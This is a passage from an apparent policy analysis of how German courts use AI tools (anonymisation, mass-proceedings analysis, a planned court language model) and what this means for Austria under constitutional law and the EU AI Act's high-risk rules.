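German judges' groups also want better technology. The judges' federation wants AI support tailored to the courts, according to *Richterbund fürchtet KI-erzeugte Klagewelle* (2026). Gaugele, in *Richterbund warnt*, adds that lawyers are ahead of judges in some areas of technology. The judges' association in Saxony-Anhalt wants judges to be allowed to use professional AI so they can keep up, according to Mittelstand Cafe.

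Lawyers have made the same argument. Winfried Bausback, who heads the CSU's group of lawyers in Bavaria, warned of a large imbalance between law firms and companies on one side and the courts on the other. According to the Bayerische Staatszeitung, the legal scholar Carsten Herresthal also called for the courts to adapt faster.

The presidents of Germany's higher regional courts and its Federal Court of Justice agree that courts everywhere need access to AI tools. But in May 2026 they took a position close to Summer's. Their *Grundlagenpapier 2026 zum Einsatz von KI und algorithmischen Systemen in der Justiz* (2026) states that courts should use AI to improve quality and speed, but not to save on staff. The presidents expect the greatest short-term benefits in repetitive preparatory work. They have an interest in protecting their courts' posts, but they also want the technology, so they have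 little reason to understate what it can do.

### What German courts have learned so far

The clearest results come from anonymisation, which courts must do before publishing their decisions. Bavaria and Lower Saxony use a tool called ALeKS. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry's association, reports that in May 2026 Bavaria began a project using ALeKS to anonymise and publish 50,000 decisions over the coming years. Hesse and Baden-Württemberg developed a similar tool, JANO, which went into regular use in December 2025, at first only in the civil courts.

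The German government wrote that both tools already achieve higher hit rates than people doing the work by hand. It did not say how much higher, who measured the rates, or how much time the tools save.

An anonymisation tool's accuracy, even if very high, is little evidence of how well AI summarises filings. Anonymisation errors are easy to count because a name either remains in the text or does not, whereas two judges may disagree about what a summary should include. The Austrian ministry could test a summarising tool on closed cases with long filings. Judges would check how often the tool's summary included the facts the final judgment relied on, and how long they needed to verify it.

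Other German projects are closer to the Austrian problem. Lower Saxony is developing a tool called MAKI to analyse files and submissions in mass proceedings, where courts receive large numbers of very similar claims. In the Justizministerkonferenz's *KI-Einsatz im Zivilprozess effektiv gestalten* (2026), the state justice ministers also describe mass proceedings as a particularly good use for AI. They want it to help courts organise files and set the two sides' arguments side by side.

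In mass proceedings, a tool can compare each new claim with hundreds of earlier ones and show the judge only the differences. It cannot do this for one tenant's dispute with one landlord, so a tool that works well on mass claims may not help with the filings Austrian judges complain about.

Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia have also planned a language model for the courts with two universities, according to contract papers published by North Rhine-Westphalia's state parliament. The two states expected to test a prototype in the first three quarters of 2026 and then write a final report. If that report includes error rates and working times, it would be more useful to Austria than the results on anonymisation.

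### Why a human judge must decide

Sporrer wrote in 2025 that official decisions, and above all the core of judges' work, must be left to people. She cited Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts fully automated decisions. Any such decision that used personal data would need an explicit legal basis and safeguards for the people affected.

A new law alone would probably not be enough to introduce automated judgments. Article 83 of Austria's constitution guarantees everyone the right to their lawful judge, and Article 87 makes judges independent. Bettina Mielke, president of the regional court in Ingolstadt, similarly said that Germany's constitution does not allow AI to replace a judge's decision. But she considers digital support for the courts, including AI, urgently necessary.

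According to Müller's *Richter KI* (2026), the CSU's lawyers in Bavaria want courts to start using AI for simple cases such as traffic offences. Copying this in Austria would do little to relieve its district courts, because administrative authorities handle most traffic offences there.

A judge who signs whatever a tool suggests meets the requirement only formally. The German government lists automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, among the risks. The court presidents' full paper, *Grundlagenpapier 2026* (2026), warns that people lose control if they cannot follow how a system reached its result. Page numbers in a summary would help a judge check it, but the judge needs time to look them up. Judges who already work evenings and weekends may be tempted to skip this check, so AI would be safer in courts with enough staff.

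### When the EU's rules for high-risk AI apply

The EU's AI Act classes systems as high-risk if they help judges to research and interpret facts and the law, or to apply the law to a specific case. These systems must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. Purely administrative uses, such as anonymising judgments, are exempt. According to Gottwald and Schneider, systems that only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare someone else's work can also be exempt.

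Most tools Austrian courts already use are therefore probably not high-risk. Summarising tools are harder to classify. The ministry could argue that a summary only prepares the judge's work, but a tool that selects which of a tenant's facts the judge sees first may influence the judgment. The research tools judges want also come close to meeting the definition of high-risk AI, although a simple search function would probably be exempt.

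Some relief is possible without AI. The presidents' full paper notes that the act does not cover programs that only follow fixed rules written by people. The ministry could use such a program to help calculate expert witnesses' fees, one of the tasks Fischer wanted to take away from judges.

The high-risk rules for courts will apply from 2 December 2027. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that came into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review. One reason was that the technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the first harmonised standard appeared that month and that the others were still in development.

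The ministry could therefore introduce a summarising tool in 2027, before the high-risk rules apply. Designing the tool to meet those rules from the start would still make sense, since changing it later could be expensive.

The German court presidents expect AI to require large investments in equipment and specialist staff. Sporrer wrote in 2025 that her ministry had no separate budget for AI because the federal computing centre (Bundesrechenzentrum) develops and runs the courts' systems. Without a cost estimate, the government cannot show that AI tools would be cheaper than the associations' 320 posts, at €45 million a year. If the ministry needed its own specialists, their posts would also have to fit within a total that the coalition has agreed not to raise.
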